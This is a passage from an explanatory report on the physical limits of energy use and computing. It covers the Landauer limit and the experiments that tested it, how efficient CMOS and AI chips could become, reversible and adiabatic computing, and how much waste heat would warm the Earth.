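| Source | 1 TW | 10 TW | 100 TW | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel reserves | 520 years | 52 years | 5 years | 5.5, 55 or 550 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year without capture |
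| Ordinary reactors, known uranium | 37 years | 3.7 years | 4 months | Fuel |
| Breeders, known uranium | 2,200 years | 220 years | 22 years | Start-up fuel for only about 10 TW; plutonium |
| Breeders, uranium from seawater | 1.2 million years | 120,000 years | 12,000 years | Extraction untested at scale; plutonium |
| Fusion, known lithium | 27,000 years | 2,700 years | 270 years | No working power plant |
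| Solar panels on sunny land | 50,000 km² | 500,000 km² | 5 million km² | Storage and panel production |

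## What is the least energy a computation can use?

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A current AI chip uses about 20 million times as much energy for a single 4-bit operation, partly because each operation erases many bits. Ordinary chips could probably become a few hundred times more efficient, and a computation matching the brain might then use a fifth of a watt.

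### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit is any physical system with two distinguishable states, such as a bead resting in one of two hollows. Erasing it means putting it into a standard state, say 0, whichever state it was in before. The laws of motion work backwards as well as forwards, so two different situations can't turn into exactly the same one. Whether the bit was 0 or 1 must therefore still make a difference somewhere, usually in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

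The amount of heat follows from the bit's entropy, which is k ln W for a system with W equally likely states. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and an erased bit has none. Total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q released at temperature T adds Q/T to their entropy, which gives

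heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K this minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Rolf Landauer of IBM published the argument in 1961, and the minimum is now called the Landauer limit.

The limit is proportional to temperature: it is 3.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 373 K and 0.74 × 10⁻²¹ joules in liquid nitrogen at 77 K. But cooling a computer on Earth to 77 K doesn't save energy overall. Even a perfect refrigerator would need another 2.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules to move that heat into a room at 300 K, which brings the total back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

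Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, and three of the four possible inputs give the same output, 0. A computer that kept enough information to work backwards would avoid erasure, so this minimum would not apply to each of its steps.

### Tests with a single bead

Antoine Bérut and colleagues reported the first experimental test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), by Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, describes it in detail. Their bit was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, which gave the bead two places to rest, one for 0 and one for 1.

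To erase the bit, they first dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the two places from over 8 kT to 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead towards 0, and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a camera and calculated the heat from the force on it and the distance it moved.

The push lasted between 5 and 40 seconds, and slower pushes released less heat. The fitted curve gives an average of 2.3 kT for a 5-second push and about 1.0 kT for a 30-second one. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical limit of 0.69 kT. Some individual erasures released less heat than the limit because random collisions pushed the bead the right way, but the average did not.

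The method doesn't count the energy the equipment used. The laser alone used about 10²⁰ times the limit in 30 seconds. The bead sometimes ended up in the wrong place, so Bérut and colleagues averaged the heat over successful erasures only.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. They photographed a 200-nanometre-wide particle every 10 milliseconds and used electrodes to push it as if it were in a double well with a 13 kT barrier. Extrapolating their measurements to very slow cycles, they found that erasing the bit took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to one side. The control took only 0.05 kT, which is strong evidence that the work was needed to erase the bit and not to manipulate the particle.

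*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes experiments on other systems. In one, charge moved through a resistor without erasing information, and far less than kT ln 2 became heat. Another used a single atom. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports that erasing a bit stored in two unequal wells can take less than kT ln 2. This fits the theory, because resetting the bit to the larger well leaves it with some entropy, so less entropy has to go into the surroundings.

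### Objections to the principle

Some physicists and philosophers still reject the principle. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) objects that a computer's memory holds a definite 0 or 1, so calling the two equally likely would make sense only after thermal noise had destroyed the data.

Bennett (2011) argues in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that an eraser built to work on either value of a bit releases kT ln 2 of heat even if somebody knows the value. At some point the eraser must remove the barrier between the two values. The bit then spreads into twice as much room without doing any useful work, like gas leaking into an empty chamber, and the eraser releases the heat when it squeezes the bit back. A program can avoid releasing this heat by using what it knows. For example, if it has two identical copies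 of a number, it can clear one by subtracting the other from it.

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, has criticised Landauer's principle for two decades. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), he points out that the usual formula gives a lower entropy for a bit that is probably 0. If the probability is 90%, the formula gives 0.33k, but the erasure procedures in the literature still require an entropy increase of k ln 2, or 0.69k. This is a problem for the general formula, but not for the figure of kT ln 2 for a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

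Norton's more serious objection concerns thermal fluctuations, the random jostling that can undo any very small process. For a step to be more likely to finish than to slip back, it has to create entropy:

entropy created = k ln (probability of finishing ÷ probability of slipping back)

For a step to succeed with odds of 1,000 to 1, it must create at least 6.9k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. That is ten times the minimum for erasing a bit, and it applies whether or not the step erases anything. Norton concludes that the least energy a computation can use depends on the number of steps and how reliable they must be.

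In *Shakin' All Over*, Myrvold (2020) replies with a proof that allows for fluctuations of any size. It shows that a process that resets either of two distinguishable states to the same final state must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of heat on average. Myrvold also argues that sufficiently slow processes can come arbitrarily close to this minimum.

Norton and Myrvold later called their analyses compatible in a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin' …"* (2023). This is probably because Myrvold leaves out the outside machinery that changes the forces on the system, while Norton includes the energy needed to drive each step to completion. If Norton is right, real computers need more energy than Landauer's minimum, so kT ln 2 remains a safe lower bound for erasing a bit. Whether he is right matters more for computers that avoid erasure, because his energy requirement would apply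 to them too.

### Why chips use so much more

Thermal noise would constantly flip a bit held by a barrier of only kT ln 2, making it useless. The chance that noise carries a bit over a barrier of energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT). An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.8 GHz. If a tenth of them switched in each cycle, a barrier of 40 kT would allow about 60 errors a second. A barrier of 60 kT, which is 87 times the Landauer limit, would allow one error every three months.

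Wires take much more energy than that. In an ordinary chip, charging a wire and then discharging it turns CV² into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. A wire one millimetre long has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads, so at 0.7 volts each cycle takes 10⁻¹³ joules, or 34 million times the limit.

Halving the voltage cuts this energy by three-quarters. In theory transistors can switch at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites circuit studies in which the most efficient voltage is around 200 millivolts. Below that, the extra energy lost to leaking current outweighs the saving.

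The table combines their figures for parts of a chip with figures for whole operations. CMOS is the standard technology for making chips. NVIDIA lists its new Rubin GPU at 35 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. The GPU reportedly draws 2.3 kW (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*).

| | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
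|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit, minimum at 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switching a CMOS gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| 4-bit operation, Rubin | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 23 million |
| 16-bit operation, Rubin | 5.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 200 million |
| 16-bit operation, H100 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 250 million |
| Moving a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

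The highest figure for a gate can't apply to the newest chips, since a Rubin GPU completes a whole 4-bit operation with less energy.

Memory access uses the most energy per bit. Reading a 4-bit number from memory takes 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, as much as 300 operations on it. A chip therefore has to use each number hundreds of times per read before arithmetic uses more energy than memory, which is why serving many users with each fetch of a model's parameters saves so much energy.

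### How much further can ordinary chips improve?

Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could eventually reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × V²

A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch during each operation, that is 30 switches per operation. Real chips also need control circuits, and the H100 seems to use at least ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier. Ho and colleagues therefore allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

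| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The estimate is the geometric mean of the results from many random draws from these ranges. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the true limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

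The estimate covers conventional digital chips that erase information. It excludes optical links between components, analogue computing, carbon nanotubes, and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might use less energy. But it also understates the energy conventional chips need, because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data to and from main memory.

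Chips have become more energy-efficient since the H100 came out in 2022, mostly by using less precise numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin does about 1.7 × 10¹² operations per joule, only a quarter more than the H100. At 4 bits, it does 1.5 × 10¹³. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 2.1 × 10¹² for Meta's MTIA, an older and more specialised chip, which is more than Rubin does at 16 bits.

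Rubin uses about 170 times the estimated minimum energy for 16-bit operations and 310 times the minimum for 4-bit ones. The ratios differ because Ho and colleagues assume that a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, while on Rubin it takes about a ninth. If efficiency kept improving at the historical rate of 40% a year, chips would reach the limit in 15 to 17 years, or in 10 to 22 years allowing for the estimate's factor-of-five uncertainty. AI engineers could reach the limit sooner, but they could not get the same kind of chip past it.

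### The brain on the same scale

The brain runs on 20 watts at about 310 K, where erasing a bit takes at least 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. We can infer little from this limit about how efficient the brain is, because nobody knows how many bits it erases.

If 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, in the middle of Carlsmith's range, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, or 67 million times the limit for erasing one bit. But a synapse also weights the signal it passes on, which resembles a multiplication. If each signal is equivalent to a 4-bit operation that erases 300 bits, the brain would use about 220,000 times the minimum energy. Much of the excess would go on moving charge along nerve fibres and keeping signals distinguishable from noise, as it does in chips.

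Counting FLOPs doesn't settle the comparison either, because the count describes the computer needed to match the brain rather than what the brain itself does. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about three times as many as Rubin at 4 bits. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, Rubin is 30 times as efficient as the brain. If it takes 10¹⁷, the brain is 330 times as efficient as Rubin and roughly at the estimated CMOS limit.

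### A brain's worth of computing at three efficiencies

The table gives the power needed to match a brain using 4-bit arithmetic. The Landauer column assumes 300 bit erasures per operation, the geometric mean of Ho and colleagues' range for transistor switches. Its figures would be ten times lower with 30 erasures and ten times higher with 3,000.

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Rubin GPU | Estimated CMOS limit | Landauer limit |
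|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.7 W | 2 mW | 0.009 mW |
| 10¹⁵ | 66 W | 0.2 W | 0.9 mW |
| 10¹⁷ | 6.6 kW | 21 W | 86 mW |
| 10²¹ | 66 MW | 210 kW | 860 W |

These figures are for chips running at their peak rate. Including the rest of the data centre raises the 66 watts to about 160, using Epoch AI's ratio of total power to GPU power. The precision of the arithmetic has a larger effect than this overhead. At 16 bits, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 570 watts on Rubin and 3.4 watts at the CMOS limit.

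Fetching data from memory could use the most energy. If a chip fetched each 4-bit number from main memory and used it for only two operations, as when a model generates text for a single user, fetching alone would take 10 kW at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Reaching a fifth of a watt would therefore require memory much closer to the arithmetic circuits, or software that used each number many thousands of times per fetch.

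If engineers solved that problem, the 55 GW that data centres use now could run about 260 billion brain-equivalents continuously, more than 30 for every person alive. But once chips reached their limit, doubling the amount of computing would double the power needed, unless programs needed fewer operations or engineers found a different way to compute.

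## Can reversible computing go below that minimum?

A computer that erases nothing could in principle use less energy per step than the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. Present hardware uses far more than that. The most advanced test chip so far used about 30% less energy than an ordinary circuit doing the same work, about the same improvement that ordinary AI chips make in a year. Larger savings require running chips more slowly, so more chips are needed for the same work. This makes sense only where chips are cheap compared with power.

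### A gate that loses nothing

A logic gate is reversible if you can always work out its inputs from its outputs. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains that such a gate needs as many outputs as inputs, and that each combination of inputs must produce a different combination of outputs. An AND gate has too few outputs, but the Toffoli gate is reversible. It takes three bits, A, B and C, leaves A and B unchanged, and flips C if A and B are both 1.

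| Inputs A, B, C | Toffoli outputs | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

Each combination of bits appears only once among the Toffoli gate's outputs, so 1, 1, 1 can only have come from 1, 1, 0. But an AND gate's output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of A and B. When C starts at 0, the Toffoli gate's third output equals A AND B, so the gate can compute AND. Doing so requires an extra input bit set to 0 and produces two leftover bits.

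### Bennett's method

A long calculation fills the memory with leftovers, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Landauer therefore thought reversible computing was a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way round the problem in 1973:

1. Run the program forwards with reversible gates and keep every leftover bit.
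2. Copy the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing.
3. Run the program backwards, so that each gate undoes its own work and the leftover bits return to 0.

The memory then holds only the input and the answer. For a language model, this could mean erasing far fewer bits. A model with 27 billion parameters does 54 billion operations per token. At 300 erasures per operation, an ordinary chip erases about 16 trillion bits per token, while the token contains about 17 bits.

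Bennett's method takes twice as long as the original program, and its record grows with every step. In 1989 Bennett showed how to shorten the record by saving the program's state at intervals and recomputing the parts in between. For a program divided into 1,024 sections, one version keeps at most 63 saved states at a time but takes about four times as long as the original program.

### Charging slowly

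Avoiding erasure would save almost nothing in today's chips, because charging their wires and gates takes far more energy. An ordinary gate loses ½CV² each time it charges a wire of capacitance C to voltage V. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually over a time T. The current is then only CV/T, and the heat it produces in a resistance R is the current squared times R times T:

energy lost = (RC ÷ T) × CV²

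Doubling T halves the loss. When the voltage ramps down again, the charge flows back into the supply for reuse.

Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS* that the logic has to be reversible too, because the charge can flow back only along a path that the data keeps open. If a gate has erased the data, the circuit has to dump the charge, which wastes about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic can therefore save energy even when a chip is still far above that limit.

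Thornton adds two losses to the formula, a fixed residue from imperfect switching and a leakage that grows with time:

energy lost = (RC ÷ T) × CV² + residue + leakage power × T

The table assumes a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, a resistance of 10,000 ohms, 0.7 volts, a leakage of 1 nanoamp and no residue. An ordinary gate with these values would lose 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

| Ramp time | Lost in resistance | Lost to leakage | Saving over an ordinary gate |
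|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ns | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 0.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 44-fold |
| 2.6 ns | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 66-fold |
| 10 ns | 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 33-fold |
| 1,700 ns | 0.003 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1,200 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | None; it loses five times as much |

In the last row, the loss in the resistance equals the Landauer limit, but leakage adds far more loss than this saves. Leakage would have to fall about 400,000-fold for the total loss to come near the limit. The lowest achievable loss falls only with the square root of leakage, so cutting leakage a hundredfold allows a tenfold reduction in loss, with the circuit running at a tenth of the speed.

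Adiabatic logic also saves less energy across a whole circuit than in a single gate. Thornton notes that adiabatic circuits charge every node in every cycle, whether or not its value changes. If a tenth of the nodes in an ordinary chip change in each cycle, a 44-fold energy saving per gate shrinks to about fourfold for the whole circuit.

### What engineers have built

Researchers at MIT built the first chips of this kind in the 1990s. The circuits recovered energy, but the external power supply lost it again, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025). About a dozen programmes have since made adiabatic test chips. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that many worked as expected but none became a commercially useful design.

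Simulations suggest energy savings of roughly five- to tenfold. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) modelled a tenfold saving in switching energy for fairly ordinary gates. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) reports savings of up to about fivefold in a much newer manufacturing process, at reduced speeds.

Measured savings are smaller or come with more exclusions. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built a chip with 16 artificial neurons that recognises arrows in tiny images. At 1 MHz, it uses 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than a simulated conventional version. The higher figure comes from letting the supply voltage sag over 500 operations without a recharge. Both figures exclude the generator that supplies the rising and falling voltage and the circuits that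 turn each neuron's result into a 0 or 1. In their simulations, including the generator cuts the average saving from about 2.7-fold to 1.8-fold.

Vaire Computing, a London start-up, put the generator on the chip. Its first test chip, Ice River, contains a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. In Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, co-founder Hannah Earley says Vaire kept the logic simple, with only shift registers and adders.

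Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, both at 500 MHz. The recovery factor is the power an ordinary driver would lose on the same load, divided by the power the resonator loses. A factor of 1.41 therefore means 29% less energy, close to the 30% in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The factor of 1.77 means 44% less, but the capacitors don't compute anything. Neither figure is a good guide to the savings in a full processor, which would also have to move data to and from memory.

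Vaire intended to focus on the logic in its second chip and to make it competitive with ordinary chips on power, performance and area. The news list on Vaire's website, which runs to September 2026, includes no measurements from that chip. *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025) gives 2027 or 2028 as the company's target for a commercial product.

| Circuit | Saving | Basis |
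|---|---|---|
| Hänninen and colleagues | About 10-fold | Model of switching energy |
| *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* | Up to about 5-fold | Simulation of small circuits |
| Raghav and colleagues | 2.1- to 6.8-fold | Measured without the generator, against a simulated rival |
| Ice River, capacitors | 1.77-fold | Measured, resonator and load |
| Ice River, adder | 1.41-fold | Measured, resonator and load |

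Superconducting circuits lose much less energy but need refrigeration. In 2019, researchers in Yokohama reported an adder that lost about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per junction (the switching element) at 4.2 K. That is half the Landauer limit at room temperature, though 35 times the limit at 4.2 K. Large helium refrigerators use very roughly 300 to 1,000 joules to remove one joule at that temperature, so the total per junction is between 150 and 500 times the room-temperature limit. A CMOS gate uses at least 35,000 times that limit, so superconducting logic could still use far less energy, even with several junctions per gate.

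Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that takes an estimated five times the physical minimum energy to flip. The bit operates at −269 °C, however, so cooling takes away much of its advantage too. It also only stores data and does no reversible logic.

### Obstacles and replies

DeBenedictis considers the resonator's coil the main obstacle. Engineers rate a coil by its quality factor, Q. A resonator loses about 6% of its energy in each cycle at a Q of 100 and 0.6% at 1,000. Coils on ordinary chips usually reach a Q of only 10 or 20, at which the resonator loses a quarter to a half. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting coils, which would suit the cold control chips of quantum computers, but converting an AI accelerator such as NVIDIA's B200 would take hundreds of layers of superconducting material.

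Michael Frank, who worked on the MIT chips and is now at Vaire, argues in *Back to the Future* (2018) that some of the disappointing results come from "adiabatic" designs that still waste energy in sudden voltage jumps. In detailed simulations, one of his own designs lost as little as one electron-volt per transistor per cycle, or 56 times the Landauer limit. With 300 to 3,000 transistors per 4-bit operation, the loss per operation would be between a quarter and about twice the estimated minimum for ordinary CMOS chips. Even a very good reversible design might therefore only match the best that ordinary chips could eventually do, unless engineers also reduced leakage or the number of transistors.

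*Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (Frank, Brocato and colleagues, 2020) describes a later design that avoids the sudden jumps. It never turns a switch on while there is a voltage across it, or off while current flows through it. Each forward stage has a partner that runs the same step backwards, so the circuit clears leftover results as it goes. An AND gate needs 14 transistors, compared with six in ordinary CMOS, and each clock cycle takes eight ramp times. Frank and colleagues argue that transistors keep getting cheaper, and that manufacturers could cut leakage if they designed a process for it.

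Frank has estimated that reversible chips could eventually be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. With the values in the ramp-time table, reaching that would require 160-nanosecond ramps and about 3,700 times less leakage. At eight ramps per cycle, the clock would run at about 0.8 MHz, more than 2,000 times slower than an H100's.

Noise causes a different problem, because correcting a flipped bit leaves a record of the error that the computer must eventually erase. But most checks find no error, and Frank points out that an operation only has to be reversible for the inputs it receives. A circuit designed for a check to read 0 can recover the charge whenever it does, and dump it only after a real error. Real chips make far fewer errors than one per million operations. Even at that rate, if each error left eight bits to clear and each bit took a million times the Landauer limit,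 clearing them would use an average of eight times the limit per operation.

Norton objects that every step must create entropy to be likely to finish, even if it erases nothing. One possible answer is that a single clock drives millions of gates at once, so this entropy is created once per tick instead of once per gate. The dispute matters little for now, because present circuits dissipate tens of thousands of times more energy than either side's minimum.

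### When slower chips are worth it

Suppose a reversible chip uses a tenth as much energy per operation as an ordinary chip and runs at a tenth of the speed. It then draws a hundredth of the power, so ten reversible chips can do the work of one ordinary chip using a tenth of the power.

If an ordinary chip costs K and its lifetime power costs P, the ten slow chips cost 10K + P/10 in total. This is less than K + P only if P is more than ten times K. For any slowdown s, the condition is P > sK. This assumes that a reversible chip costs no more than an ordinary one. If it cost twice as much, a tenfold slowdown would save money only if P were more than about 21 times K.

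Today's prices are far from that. A data centre costs $35–60 million per megawatt, of which perhaps $10 million is for power equipment and cooling and so counts as part of the cost of power. Five years of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $4.4 million. P is then about $14 million and K $25–50 million, so power would have to become 17 to 35 times more expensive relative to chips before a tenfold slowdown paid off.

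An automated economy could reach that point if it cut the cost of making chips faster than it expanded its power supply. In the earlier example of a fixed energy supply, electricity rose to $4.80 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, P would be four to nine times K, enough to justify a fourfold slowdown but not a tenfold one. If chips also fell to a fifth of their price, the tenfold slowdown would easily be justified.

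Such an economy could keep adding computing without adding power, but with diminishing returns. The total speed of reversible chips is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of chips and the power supply. Earley proved in *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) that no computer, classical or quantum, can scale better than this. Doubling the computing on the same power therefore takes four times as many reversible chips, while ordinary chips at their efficiency limit would need twice the power.

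Making the extra chips also takes energy. Suppose an accelerator and its share of the server take 1,000 kWh to make, and the accelerator draws 1 kW for five years. Making and running it takes about 45,000 kWh in total. Ten slow chips would take 10,000 kWh to make and 4,400 to run, so the tenfold saving in running energy becomes a threefold saving overall.

Fast growth shrinks the saving further. If the number of chips doubled every year, an ordinary fleet would use about 9,500 kWh a year per chip, including the energy to make new ones. The reversible fleet would use 7,800 kWh for the same work, only 17% less. Reversible computing would therefore save the most energy after growth slowed, or if making chips took much less energy.

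## At what point would waste heat limit energy use on Earth?

Releasing 500 TW of waste heat would warm the Earth by about 0.8 °C, and releasing 1 PW would warm it by about 1.6 °C. At 10 PW, much of the planet would probably become uninhabitable. Waste heat from today's energy use causes only about 0.03 °C of warming. At past growth rates, energy use would take a century or more to reach these levels, but if it doubled every year, it would reach them in less than a decade. Solar panels can add much less heat than other sources, depending on the ground they cover.

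### How the Earth sheds heat

Nearly all the energy people use becomes heat. Chips turn electricity into heat at once, and a truck's fuel ends up warming its engine, tyres and the air. About half the electricity used to smelt aluminium stays in the metal as chemical energy until the metal corrodes, but such stores are small compared with total energy use.

The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. Its temperature settles at the level where outgoing radiation matches the energy coming in:

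S(1 − α) ÷ 4 + q = σT⁴

Here S is the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre), α is the share of it that the planet reflects (about 30%), and q is the waste heat released per square metre of the Earth's surface. T is the temperature at which the planet radiates, in kelvin, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Dividing by 4 averages the sunlight over the Earth's whole surface, which has four times the area of the disc that intercepts it.

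The Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so without waste heat T is 255 K, or −18 °C. The ground is about 33 °C warmer than this because greenhouse gases absorb most of the radiation it emits, and much of the radiation that escapes to space comes from colder air higher up.

Present energy use of about 20 TW, spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. Reaching 1 watt per square metre would take 510 TW. If nothing else changed, that extra watt would raise the temperature by 255 ÷ (4 × 238), or 0.27 °C.

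In practice the warming would be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C. That is roughly 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre, with a likely range of 0.6 to 1.0. Using this figure for waste heat assumes that a watt released at the ground warms the surface as much as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide.

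### Warming and timing

The table starts from 19 TW and assumes that all the energy adds heat. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, uses 2.3% a year as a round figure for growth over the past hundred years. At that rate, energy use increases tenfold every century.

| Heat released | Watts per m² | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks | Years at 2.3% a year | Years if use doubles yearly |
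|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 0.2 | 0.05 °C | 0.16 °C | 72 | 2.4 |
| 500 TW | 1.0 | 0.26 °C | 0.8 °C | 142 | 4.7 |
| 1 PW | 2.0 | 0.5 °C | 1.6 °C | 172 | 5.7 |
| 10 PW | 20 | 5 °C | 16 °C or more | 272 | 9.0 |

The figure for 10 PW is the least reliable, because feedbacks may strengthen as the planet warms. The last column measures time from the start of yearly doubling, which Binder expects only some years after full automation.

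Both warming columns show the final temperature, after the oceans have finished warming, which takes decades to centuries. An economy doubling every year would grow faster than the oceans could warm. When its energy use passed 10 PW, the surface would have warmed by only about 2.5 °C, if the heat had reached just the top 100 metres of the ocean. Most of the warming would come later, even if energy use stopped growing that day. Planners would therefore have to rely on calculations rather than temperature measurements to anticipate it.

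Unlike carbon dioxide, waste heat doesn't build up in the air for centuries. If energy use fell by half, the resulting warming from waste heat would eventually fall by about half.

In an economy that burns fossil fuels, carbon dioxide causes far more warming than waste heat. At 100 TW, waste heat would cause 0.16 °C of warming in total, while carbon dioxide would add about 0.1 °C every year. Murphy compares today's waste heat, at 0.1 watts per square metre, with a climate imbalance of about 1 watt per square metre, which is ten times as large. The imbalance is actually about 25 times as large, because his waste heat figure is per square metre of the Earth's disc, whose area is a quarter of the Earth's surface area.

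### Why solar panels differ from other sources

Fossil fuels, uranium and fusion fuel release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, so all of it adds to the Earth's heat. A power station that turns 40% of its heat into electricity releases 2.5 watts of heat for each watt it delivers, including the heat from using the electricity. Solar power beamed from satellites also adds heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have missed the Earth.

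Wind turbines and dams add almost nothing, because wind and falling water turn into heat anyway. Solar panels on the ground add heat only if they absorb more sunlight than the surface they cover:

extra heat = sunlight × (share the ground reflects − share the panel reflects)

At a desert site that receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, bright sand reflects about 35% and absorbs 130 watts. A panel that reflects 10% absorbs 180 watts and delivers 40 of them as electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it. The site and the places that use the electricity therefore gain 50 watts more heat in total than they would with bare sand. The atmosphere would have absorbed perhaps a fifth of the extra 50 watts that the sand reflected, so the planet gains about 40 watts, as much as the panel delivers.

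The table repeats the calculation for other surfaces with the same sunshine. It assumes that ground stations turn 85% of a beam from space into electricity.

| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity | Electricity if added heat is 1 PW |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel, fission or fusion, 40% efficient | 2.5 W | 0.4 PW |
| Beamed from space | 1.2 W | 0.85 PW |
| Panels on bright desert | 1.0 W | 1 PW |
| Panels on grassland that reflects 20% | 0.4 W | 2.5 PW |
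| Panels on dark sea that reflects 6% | Slightly below zero | No limit from heat |

Desert is therefore the worst place for panels in terms of heat, although it has the most sunshine and spare land. Panels would add less heat if they reflected the infrared light they can't use, which for silicon is about a fifth of sunlight. A panel on bright desert that reflected 30% of all sunlight would add only about 0.2 watts of heat per watt of electricity.

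Land would usually run out before waste heat became the limit. Getting 1 PW from deserts would take 25 million square kilometres of solar panels, almost three times the area of the Sahara. Getting 2.5 PW from grassland would take about twice the area of all the world's grazing land.

*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) counts solar power collected on the ground as adding no heat, while *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) includes the extra heat absorbed when panels darken the surface. The second method is better for deserts, where the added heat can equal the electricity delivered, but the two methods differ little for panels on darker ground.

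### How hot is too hot?

Estimates of the maximum waste heat that could be released on Earth without making it too hot range from 1 PW to more than 260 PW, mainly because they are based on different temperature limits.

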